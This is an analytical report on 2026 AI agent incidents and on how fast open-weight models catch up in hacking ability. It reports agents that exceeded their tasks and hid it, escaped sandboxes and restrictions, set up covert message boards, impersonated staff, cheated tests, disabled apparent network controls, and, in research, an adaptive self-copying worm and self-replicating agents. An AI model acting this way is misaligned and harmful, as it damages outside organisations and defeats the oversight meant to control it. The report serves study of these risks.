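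METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have made it robust, because they could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation or kept it running despite a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

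The Hugging Face attack partly fits this forecast. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not strictly a rogue deployment, but they spent days on a joint project that nobody had assigned them. They also appear to have been trying to pass a test rather than gain lasting power, which matches the motive METR had described.

The study is limited as evidence about clustering because all four participants were large American companies, with no weaker developer for comparison. METR also tried not to invite comparisons among the four. It allowed companies to withdraw silently and to remove non-public information, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The study is decent evidence that agents at leading developers could do something dangerous in early 2026, but it contains no evidence that agents elsewhere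 could not.

### The 44 incidents in METR's catalogue

METR also published *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The list excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the cases never affected an outside system.

METR scored each incident on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and on deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting an active investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier. Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the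 user even on a closer look.

The cases came from the following places:

| Where METR got the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published account of Claude Mythos Preview | 13 |
| Anthropic's published account of Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 |
| Anthropic's published account of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| METR's own tests of models that the four companies shared | 18 |
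| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

Of the 24 public cases, Anthropic has 21, OpenAI has three, and Google and Meta have none. These counts depend on what has been disclosed, so they don't show which companies' agents are most dangerous. METR could include an incident only if somebody had described it in enough detail, and Anthropic describes individual incidents in the long technical documents it publishes with its models. A company that publishes nothing could have no cases in the count even if its agents had caused incidents.

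The 18 cases from METR's own tests are also a partial count. METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, and chose the most interesting after a quick review.

The catalogue is slightly better evidence about the effect of model strength, because Anthropic made and documented all three Claude models. It lists 13 incidents for Mythos Preview, seven for Opus 4.7, and one for Opus 4.6, which is older and clearly weaker than Mythos Preview. We would expect this pattern if stronger models caused more incidents, but also if Anthropic had started to look harder or to write up its findings at greater length. METR did not count how many runs each model had, so nobody can convert the incident counts into rates.

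A smaller problem with the scores is that Opus 4.7 graded its own seven incidents along with the others. METR had fixed the tier first, which limits how much a lenient grader could change, but small differences in score between Claude models and others deserve little weight.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, Mills reported in Axios that there had been tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest published count. As Anews relays the definition, an incident is a case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including getting around guardrails, creating message boards, escaping from sandboxes, taking over websites, and trying to avoid monitoring.

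This definition is much looser than the one used for the table of confirmed cases. It covers both real-world use and internal tests, and includes the failed attempts mentioned earlier. Most of the cases are not known to have caused real-world harm. Mills's unnamed sources expected the total to grow.

The sources did not say how many of the cases came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Of 20,000 cases, 2,000 would remain if 90 percent came from such tests, and 18,000 would remain if 10 percent did. Either figure would be alarming, but the larger one would suggest that agents misbehave much more often without provocation.

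A rough comparison suggests that few of the cases affected outside organisations. OpenAI had notified a little over 100 organisations by the time of the Axios report. If each notice corresponded to a separate case, that would be about 0.5 percent of the 20,000 cases. The true share could be higher, because many agents can affect the same organisation, as hundreds did at Hugging Face, and because OpenAI was still reviewing its records.

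The figure is almost no help in judging whether incidents cluster, because it is a combined total for two companies and comes with no equivalent for other developers. Tens of thousands of cases would be a striking difference if another developer had reported zero, but none has.

### Incidents beside capability

The next table shows these counts alongside each developer's rank on Epoch AI's capabilities index, using the September 2026 scores given earlier. AISI's test appears under both OpenAI and Anthropic because it involved both companies' models.

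| Developer | Best score on Epoch AI's index | Confirmed cases that reached outsiders | Public cases in METR's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 166 | 7 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 164 | 5 | 21 |
| Google | Lower | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | Lower | 0, with 1 unconfirmed | 0 |

The two companies with the strongest models have the most incidents in both columns, but each ranks first in only one. A two-point difference on the index therefore can't explain much about which of them has more incidents.

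The same two companies have the most known incidents and the strongest models. If there are eight large developers and incidents have nothing to do with capability, this overlap would occur by chance 1 time in 28, or about 4 percent of the time. That is some evidence of a real connection, although it assumes that all eight developers were equally likely to disclose their incidents.

The size of the gap in incidents is harder to explain by capability alone. By Epoch AI's figures, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, four months is about 5 points, which would put the best open-weight model at roughly 161 in September. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, and OpenAI describes the research model that led the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to Sol. So by autumn there were probably open-weight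 models about as capable overall as the models in that attack, but there is no comparable incident involving them on the public record.

The index may exaggerate how close the developers are in dangerous capabilities. It combines many kinds of task, and in the hacking tests described earlier GLM-5.3 did much worse than GPT-6 Astra, although the tests differed. A follower can be five points behind on the index and much further behind at breaking into networks. It also takes time for a new model to cause an incident. OpenAI's agents were leaving each other notes for about two months before the attack.

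### Why the cause stays open

Even a perfect correlation between capability and incidents would leave the cause unclear, because capability rises along with compute, the number of agents and users, revenue, and public reporting. A developer with a lot of compute can train a stronger model and run more agents. The stronger model attracts more users, whose payments fund more compute and staff who search old records and publish reports on what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic are high on all of these.

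In an invented example, three developers have capability scores of 1, 2 and 3, carry out 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 agent runs, and have 2, 4 and 6 incidents. Capability alone could explain the incidents, at two per point. So could the number of runs alone, at two per 1,000, or both together, at one per point plus one per 1,000 runs. All three explanations fit the data perfectly, and adding a fourth developer with 4 points, 4,000 runs and 8 incidents wouldn't help to choose between them.

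A developer that broke the pattern would help to decide between the three analysts. If one had a capability score of 3 but carried out only 1,000 runs, the first analyst would predict six incidents, the second two, and the third four.

At least four factors could explain differences in incident counts among real developers: capability, the compute used to run models, number of users, and openness about accidents. Estimating the effect of each, plus a baseline, means estimating five numbers, and four companies are too few to determine them even if the data were flawless. Here the counts are also small, and each company uses its own definition of what to count. Differences in how well companies confine their agents would add a sixth unknown.

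The cases outside the leading developers at least partly break the pattern. AISI had strong models but carried out only 122 runs, and Trajectory Labs had about 40 agents. These cases suggest that a small operator can have an incident without a huge number of runs if its model is strong enough.

But AISI and Trajectory Labs had both made trouble more likely. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI had no purpose-built, real-time monitoring of its agents, in addition to the open internet connection and missing filters described earlier. Trajectory Labs set an impossible task and told its agents never to give up. OpenAI's hacking test had similar conditions. The conditions of the run may explain more of the incidents than the model's strength or the operator's size.

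In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI said that such risks arise at all large AI developers and that the suit singles out one company, according to Inc. Russia. As the defendant, OpenAI has an interest in making this argument, but the three hacked companies in Google's case lend it some support. If OpenAI is right, other companies with similar compute and tests should find similar numbers of incidents once they have searched their records as thoroughly.

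The most informative case would be a developer that ran a weaker model on a huge scale, gave it hard hacking tasks with poor containment, and published everything it found. Many minor incidents and no serious ones would support the premise about skill, while serious incidents as well would suggest that scale and carelessness matter more than the model's strength. Tencent comes closest among the known cases because it is a large company outside the top group, but it was testing other companies' models and has not said how many runs it did.

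## Does the pattern reflect who looks and who discloses?

OpenAI's answer to the California lawsuit implies that other large companies have had similar incidents that nobody has found or reported. If so, the known cases cluster at OpenAI and Anthropic because incidents there are more likely to be found and disclosed. Security specialists argue instead that the incidents happened because the companies confined their agents badly. Either explanation could in principle account for the pattern even if the strength of the models played no part.

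### Two developers with the same number of incidents

An incident enters the public record only if someone logs what the agent did, notices the incident in the logs and publishes it. Suppose two invented developers, Cedar and Dogwood, each have 20 incidents in a year. Cedar logs 90 percent in enough detail, notices 80 percent of those and publishes 75 percent of what it notices, so it publishes 54 percent of the total, or about 11 incidents. Dogwood logs half in enough detail, notices a fifth of those and publishes a tenth of what it notices, which is 1 percent of the total. It has an 82 percent chance of publishing nothing all year.

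Outsiders can narrow this gap, so the table also includes a chance that a victim or researcher exposes any given incident and traces it to the developer.

| Chance that outsiders expose and trace an incident | Cedar's expected public incidents | Dogwood's expected public incidents | Chance that Dogwood has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.8 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 5% | 11.3 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 15% | 12.2 | 3.2 | 3% |

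The last column determines how strongly a clean record suggests that a developer had no incidents. Suppose you initially think Dogwood is equally likely to have had 20 incidents or none. If outsiders never expose anything, a year with no publicly known incidents should lower your probability of 20 incidents only from 50 to 45 percent. If outsiders expose 5 percent of incidents, it should fall to 23 percent, and if they expose 15 percent, to 3 percent.

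### Old cases that turned up in searches

The companies that searched hardest had missed or held back a lot. Anthropic had complete records of its three break-ins, but Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* says the break-ins went "unnoticed for months" until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, which still missed the January case.

Google's case was similar. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* dates the break-ins to May 2026, during a test by Irregular. Irregular says it notified the developers in late July, and the public heard about the break-ins in September. With Google's case included, Irregular ran the tests in five of the 15 confirmed cases, one more than the earlier table shows. Irregular says that Google's case had the same cause as those already reported and is not a separate incident.

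Some of the delay at OpenAI came after people had noticed the activity. A moderator of DSEwiki found the agents' messages in June and began deleting them, and SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI employees started visiting the site after the activity had stopped. The public learned about it from outsiders in September. The 84-day delay in the Medicare case lasted until 10 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

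Given these delays, even Cedar's figures in the example may be generous, and a company that has never searched its records is unlikely to have a meaningful count. But the delays don't show that such a company would find as many cases as OpenAI did if it searched.

Companies may also have mixed motives for what they disclose. The blogger Zvi complains in *What Also Happened* that OpenAI buried its disclosures in Friday afternoon announcements and left the affected organisations to decide whether to go public. By contrast, Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, called Anthropic's disclosure an "unimpressive marketing move" in TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*. Leading developers could have a reason to publicise their models' break-ins if these make the models look powerful. This motive seems unlikely to explain much, since California now cites OpenAI's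 own admissions against it in court.

### Who went looking, and where

Outside investigators have mostly studied the largest companies. METR's study of agents inside AI companies covered four of them, all American. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack depended on an invitation from OpenAI. METR planned to spend two days there, and OpenAI then invited it back twice and gave it fuller records. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training. No smaller developer has had a comparable public investigation, so the most detailed evidence about agents comes from companies where people already expected problems.

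Even the victims sometimes look for one company in particular. The Wikimedia Foundation searched its own sites after the DSEwiki story and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents. According to the statement quoted in Willison (2026), the search focused on agents operated by OpenAI, so it could easily have missed anyone else's.

Other outside researchers searched public records without first choosing a company, and they also linked activity to OpenAI. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied the public logs of a web security service in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. They found about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents, with stronger evidence from 6 March onwards. The agents attempted to hack public data providers three times. The researchers, most of whom work at or with the AI oversight laboratory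 Transluce, link at least some of this activity to groups of agents already attributed to OpenAI.

A week later, the team added a Portuguese web archive to its search. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents aggressively probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and agencies in five states. Two hacking attempts failed, one against the US Department of Education and one against Canada's national library and archive. The team found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

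These searches are better evidence than the companies' own disclosures, but the researchers could name a company only when the agents revealed it. The agents on DSEwiki identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Another developer's agents might leave similar traces without identifying their developer, and some of the 30,000 scans could be theirs.

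A misuse case from the autumn shows that victims can be unaware of a break-in. Someone used an AI agent to attack the search company Perplexity for two weeks, and Perplexity's own monitoring caught it. Perplexity then found the attacker's server, where publicly accessible files showed that the agent had broken into two other companies. Perplexity notified both, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026). Those two break-ins might never have become public if the attacker had secured the files or Perplexity had not investigated.

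### Removing the cases that developers disclosed themselves

A rough way to correct for disclosure is to leave out every case that became known because the developer disclosed it. In eight of the 15 confirmed cases, the developer told the public or the victim. All eight were at OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta's case would be a ninth if TechRadar's article on rogue models is right that the company revealed it.

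| | All 15 confirmed cases | The 7 that others brought to light |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer or its contractor ran the agents | 11 (73%) | 3 (43%) |
| Someone else ran the agents | 4 (27%) | 4 (57%) |
| The model probably came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | 13 (87%) | 5 (71%) |

The three remaining cases at leading developers are Hugging Face, DSEwiki and the Google test. Much of the evidence that incidents happen at the leading developers therefore comes from their own willingness to report them. The evidence linking incidents to the leading developers' models is stronger. Five of the seven cases involved those models, and nobody has publicly named the model in the other two, WorkOS and Tencent, so the true number could be anywhere from five to seven.

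Seven cases are very few. The correction may also be too strong, because a developer with more incidents has more to disclose, and this method discards that information. Nor does it correct for the extra attention OpenAI gets from outsiders.

AISI's July test avoids most of these problems because one tester published results for several models. But The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns that AISI has not established that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran under matching conditions, so even this comparison is only weak evidence that the models differ.

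### What is known about Chinese agents

Reporting bias matters most for China, because Eric Xu's view rests on an absence of incidents there, and similar events may simply go unseen.

Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, from October 2026, describes an assessment of technical papers that Chinese developers released that year. The papers show their agents cheating and trying to break out of contained tests, much as OpenAI's agents did. This is fairly good evidence, because the companies were writing about their own agents and had little reason to invent bad behaviour. But an agent can try to break out of a test without reaching an outside system.

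The Korea Times reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in a sandbox during hacking tests, according to the American firm Frontier Security. Moonshot itself said K3 was not at the frontier. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* inferred from that general standing, not from a test, that K3 probably lacked dangerous hacking abilities. A model can therefore get around a sandbox well before it matches the best American models. How much this case proves depends on how strong the sandbox was. Nobody reported that K3 harmed an outsider.

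DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, has warned in a paper co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". The warning shows that the company takes the problem seriously, but it is general and does not describe an incident.

Several things make a Chinese incident less likely to become public. Many Chinese developers withhold details of their safety tests and have no policy to protect whistleblowers, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Under rules from 2025, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not necessarily to the public. Z.AI kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had identified, all of which it said were already public. It later took the list down and said future findings would go through state databases. The article infers that the government may stop companies from disclosing things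 even when they want to.

The United States has no general legal duty to disclose every such incident either, so American companies' greater openness is partly a choice. A Chinese company might have more to lose by making the same choice. In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Ciaran Martin, who formerly ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recalls that the security expert Bruce Schneier wondered what sort of international crisis would have followed if a Chinese model had attacked Hugging Face. Martin thought Schneier had a point.

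Xu is right that open models make it easy to follow Chinese progress in capabilities. But they are little help in finding incidents inside Chinese companies, because outsiders cannot download the logs of what a company's agents did during training.

The evidence favours different views for different kinds of incident. For minor incidents and those with victims inside China, it favours the view that similar events go unseen. The agents are inclined to cause such incidents, and the chance of disclosure is probably closer to Dogwood's than to Cedar's. The Tencent case fits this, since the company acknowledged the browsing only after outside researchers had recorded it.

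For an attack like the one on Hugging Face, Xu's view still looks more likely. A foreign victim of that size would probably notice and say so, as Hugging Face did before it knew whose agents were responsible. GLM-5.3's weaker results in simulated attacks also suggest that more of its attempts would fail. But OpenAI took four more days to link the attack to its own agents, and if it had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still have been looking for the culprit. So the lack of a known Chinese case of this kind is moderate evidence at best.

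### Did poor containment cause the incidents?

Joshua Saxe, who started the team at Meta that tests models' hacking abilities, told the podcast ChinaTalk that basic, known security practices, namely better sandboxes and people watching for misbehaviour, would have stopped these incidents. He blamed a culture in which teams work under enormous time pressure and treat security much as graduate students might in a university computer lab. Saxe said he could not speak directly to what had happened inside the companies. He has since co-founded a security company, so he has some commercial interest in the diagnosis.

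Martin agrees about the basic mistake, writing that nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI was fully monitoring the agents in real time and that it is unclear whether anyone could have stopped them. AISI ran its test the week after OpenAI's disclosure. Martin argues that AISI's incident would not have happened if it had introduced live monitoring and a way to stop agents immediately. AISI has since promised to do both.

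Martin is right to insist on control as well as monitoring. Monitoring alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI let its test continue after the alert in June, and its automatic shutdown failed in September.

If good containment would have prevented the incidents, poor containment was a necessary condition for them, but the agents' skill may also have been necessary. Suppose that one test environment in ten has a gap in its containment, and that a weak agent gets through a gap 1 percent of the time and a strong agent 30 percent of the time. In 1,000 runs, the weak agent causes one incident on average and the strong agent causes 30. If the developer closes nine tenths of the gaps, both numbers fall by 90 percent, to 0.1 and 3, but the strong agent still causes 30 times as many incidents.

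Containment can explain the clustering only if the leading developers are worse at it than everyone else. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups, and the cases elsewhere, such as AISI's, give no reason to think smaller operators are more careful. If containment is poor everywhere, that helps explain why there are so many incidents, but not why they cluster at the leading developers.

Leading developers may still leave more gaps in containment because of the work they do. Saxe says training an agent for tasks that take days requires running thousands or tens of thousands of copies at once, and that these tasks have to resemble real work. An agent that learns to write software needs access to outside software. The more realistic the training, the harder it is to isolate. On this account, some of the poor containment results from scale, and a smaller developer avoids it only by training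 less ambitious agents.

How much containment is enough also depends on the agent. In the tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic, the internet connection was open, so even a weak agent could have reached the outside. OpenAI had not given its agents internet access or a way to talk to each other, but they obtained both by exploiting its research infrastructure, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The same barriers might have stopped a weaker model. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace told TechRadar that the surrounding infrastructure has to enforce an agent's limits, because developers cannot rely on the model to stay within them. This becomes harder as agents get better at attacking infrastructure.

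Saxe accepts this. He limited his claim to the abilities that models had at the time, "or maybe three months ago", and expected that what kept them safe then would not be enough a year later. Poor containment is therefore a second necessary condition, alongside capability, and a good reason to blame the companies.

### The agents at Epoch AI's website

The October events at Epoch AI involved poor containment at a small firm, Trajectory Labs, which had given its agents an impossible task. The firm relied on the model's built-in protections without adequate monitoring of its own, and it did not ask Epoch AI for permission. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs later admitted both failings.

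Epoch AI, the target, noticed the probing on 20 October while it was still going on, before the operator, Trajectory Labs, knew about it. Trajectory Labs discovered it by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning. If Trajectory Labs had never looked or had said nothing, Epoch AI's logs would still have contained the agents' requests, though perhaps not the sender's name.

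Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the experiment used 80 agents. If so, the 40 or so that probed the site were about half. Some agents posed as Epoch AI staff in messages to its real employees.

The two organisations then moved the experiment to a local copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were on a copy and found their way back to the real site. Trajectory Labs tightened the restrictions more than once, and agents got around them each time. From 26 October, Epoch AI agreed to take part in further experiments in which the agents had internet access, and the agents sent more than 65,000 requests. They again tried to break in and impersonate people, but this round is less clearly an agent incident because the target had consented to the experiment.

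Trajectory Labs also ran agents in environments with no network. In all three complete runs, the agents switched off what looked like the control blocking their connection. The control was fake, so nothing happened. Proper isolation kept the agents in, as Saxe would predict, but they still tried to get out.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data. On 2 November, Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests of misaligned behaviour until it had assessed the risks and added safeguards. It now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to hacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

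Epoch AI is an unusually alert target. It studies AI for a living, watches its site closely and set up a channel for the agents within hours. The high school teacher whose chemistry wiki OpenAI's agents edited probably could not have done the same. Australia plans to make AI companies report such incidents to the organisations affected, according to *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (ASPI, 2026). This would help victims who cannot investigate for themselves.

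The case counts against the claim that the most dangerous incidents appear first at the leading developers, because someone other than a leading developer ran the agents. Whether it also counts against the claim about capabilities depends on who developed the model. Trajectory Labs says the model was Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI has not verified this, but Trajectory Labs chose the model and is in a position to know.

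Argon comes from a leading developer, though it may not have been the best model available. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* calls it a substantial advance for Google but says he still prefers the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. His *AI #192* reports that two weeks after Argon, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which led a prominent index of general capability. Trajectory Labs did not need the computing power to train a model like Argon, since it could pay Google for access. If its account is right, a small firm with poor containment had a serious incident using a leading developer's model.

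## How soon can weaker developers and open models cause the same harm?

Trajectory Labs got its agents by paying for a leading developer's model. Someone who can't pay, or who doesn't want the developer watching, can wait for an open-weight model that is about as good. The shorter that wait is, the less it matters that a leading developer reaches a dangerous capability first.

Suppose the ability to break into a common type of hospital network stays dangerous for five years, until hospitals replace the equipment. If an open-weight model has the same ability after four months, the leading developer is the only one with it for about 7 percent of that time. If open-weight developers need two years, the share is 40 percent. A short lead doesn't affect the capability claim, but it greatly weakens the harm claim unless the first months are much worse than the rest.

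### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers measure the capability lag by taking the best open-weight model on a given day and finding the last date on which the best closed model was no better. Epoch AI did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its general capabilities index, and got the four-month average mentioned earlier. It counted an open-weight model as matching an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the average rose to six months.

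The lag in hacking seems to be somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has shortened.

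AISI gives less weight to the result on simulated networks because it has only a few such networks. It also did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Other measurements give similar figures. Lyptus Research rated models by how long a person would need for the hacking tasks they could complete. On its 291 tasks, open models trailed by about 5.7 months, The Decoder reports. The latest figure is from 16 October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on a hacking-only version of Epoch AI's index. It matched the scores closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another general index and matched GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older.

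| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General capability | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI and AISI use different tasks, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Together, the measurements suggest a lag of about four months in general and about six months in hacking.

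### What an average lag hides

These figures measure how old a closed model is by the time an open-weight model matches it, not how long open-weight developers will need to match today's best model. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on yaroslavvb's index, with 51 points, but Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

The time open models take to catch up has varied a lot. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4's capabilities. But only four months passed between o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open one.

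The current test is whether open-weight models can match the jump in hacking skill that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, one of the largest AISI has seen. AISI warns that its estimated lag of four to seven months does not predict whether they will. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and counting back Epoch AI's six to seven months gives January or February, before the April models. If this is the right way to read Epoch AI's figure, no open-weight model had matched the April models by mid-October, so the lag for that advance was already about six months and still growing.

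Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found that, from January to May, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind, with a plausible range of 7 to 11. Taking 8 points off GPT-6 Astra's 166 gives about 158 for the best open-weight model in September, rather than the 161 estimated earlier from the four-month lag. The lower estimate puts that model further below GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 162 and which OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. This makes it less surprising that nobody has reported a similar attack by agents running on an open-weight model.

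Public benchmarks can make followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising their scores on the public ones. GLM-5.3 may be an example. Z.ai says it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). But the model was more than half a year behind on Epoch AI's hacking index, and it failed most of Irregular's simulated attacks. The CyberGym score may well be accurate despite these results, because finding a known flaw is just a small part of breaking into a network.

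Researchers also start counting the lag too late, on the day a closed model comes out. If Patel is right that a leading developer uses its best model internally for about six months before release, its true lead could be ten months in general and about a year in hacking. These are upper limits, because followers also have their models before they publish them. Z.ai, for example, at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3.

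Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, shortens the lag, but only for abilities that the stronger model displays to customers. This may partly explain why the lag is longer in hacking. Leading developers block many hacking requests in their public products, so followers have fewer good examples to train on. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation, but this is hard to verify without knowing what Moonshot trained on.

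### Why do followers catch up faster than their compute suggests?

Under the earlier calculation, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would need seven months to more than two years to catch up. Epoch AI's data allow a closer comparison for one pair of models. DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 scored 142.2 on the general index and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, scored 142.0 and took about eight times as many operations.

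If DeepSeek had relied only on the general improvement in software, it would have needed the following times to close the gap. Hardware prices don't affect these times because the gap is measured in operations, not dollars.

| Yearly gain from software | Time to make up an eightfold gap |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 23 months |
| 10 times | 11 months |
| 50 times | 6 months |
| What happened | 3 months |

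Software would have to improve about 4,000-fold a year to make up an eightfold gap in compute in three months, and nobody believes it improves that fast. The gap has persisted since then. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took about a seventh as much training compute as GPT-5, released the previous August, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative.

Some of the difference is only apparent. Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet before releasing it, and a general index built from public benchmarks probably overstates the follower's ability. But followers have real advantages that a count of operations leaves out.

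A developer that is behind knows what is possible and roughly how the leader did it, so it can skip many of the experiments that failed. It can also build for fewer uses. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have to support very large businesses with countless uses for their models, while Z.ai can concentrate on the most valuable uses. For example, Z.ai's flagship models have not handled images. Interconnects also reports that an industry selling data for reinforcement learning is taking off in China, which would let developers buy data instead of each making their own.

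Post-training has also made it cheaper for weaker developers to follow the leaders. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model. Z.ai says that every gain came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A developer with a decent base model can therefore improve it quickly without another huge pre-training run.

A follower can also train on the leader's outputs. There is no public figure for how much of the catching up this explains, but of the follower's advantages, it depends most directly on someone else being ahead. If the leaders released their models later or guarded the outputs better, the lag would probably grow. So a short lag is not good evidence that a follower could have got there first.

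### The Toronto worm

Models far behind the frontier may be enough to cause some harm. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The WannaCry worm of 2017 hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by repairing the flaws it uses.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team based mostly at the University of Toronto, tested whether a language model could choose a new attack for each computer it encountered. They used one unnamed open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In each of 15 runs, they released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and let it work without help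 for seven days.

| Stage | Average number of machines, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Worm identified the flaw | 31.3 |
| Worm took control | 23.1 (70%) |
| Worm copied itself and kept going | 20.4 (62%) |

The paper says the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but that figure matches the share it exploited among machines whose flaw it had identified, not among all 33 machines.

The worm relied more on persistence than skill. Only 44 percent of its attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded, and most failures came from badly written attack code, but each copy could try again where another had failed. The worm also exploited three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings about them.

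The worm ran on the processors of the machines it had taken over, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing. This weakens the premise about the compute needed to run a model, because a criminal could steal some of it.

Guan and colleagues made the test easy in several ways. Every machine had at least one flaw the worm could exploit, every machine could reach every other, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or anything else that would detect an attack. The worm made no effort to hide, and it took about five days to reach half the network, which would give a real defender some time to react. The study therefore shows that a modest open-weight model can attack many kinds of poorly protected machine, one after another, but not that such a worm would get far in a well-run company.

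The worm did not find any previously unknown flaws either, and building such a worm still takes technical expertise, according to the University of Toronto. The researchers wrote a lot of supporting software for the model, including tools for copying the worm, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to do the copying alone. They think earlier tests underestimated small models by giving them too little such support. If they are right, a skilled attacker can make up for part of the capability lag with engineering, and AISI's figures may be a little too reassuring.

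A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into a vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, succeeded in 33 percent of attempts. That matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but was far below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 81 percent. The previous generation of leading models had done worse than Qwen, with Claude Opus 4 succeeding in 6 percent of attempts and GPT-5 in none.

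### How harm starts outside the leading developers

If a leading developer sells access to its model, someone who wants to misuse it does not have to wait for weaker developers to catch up. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it considered likely to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations around the world. The attackers got the model to ignore its safeguards, and it then carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work on its own. According to Guan and colleagues, people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign.

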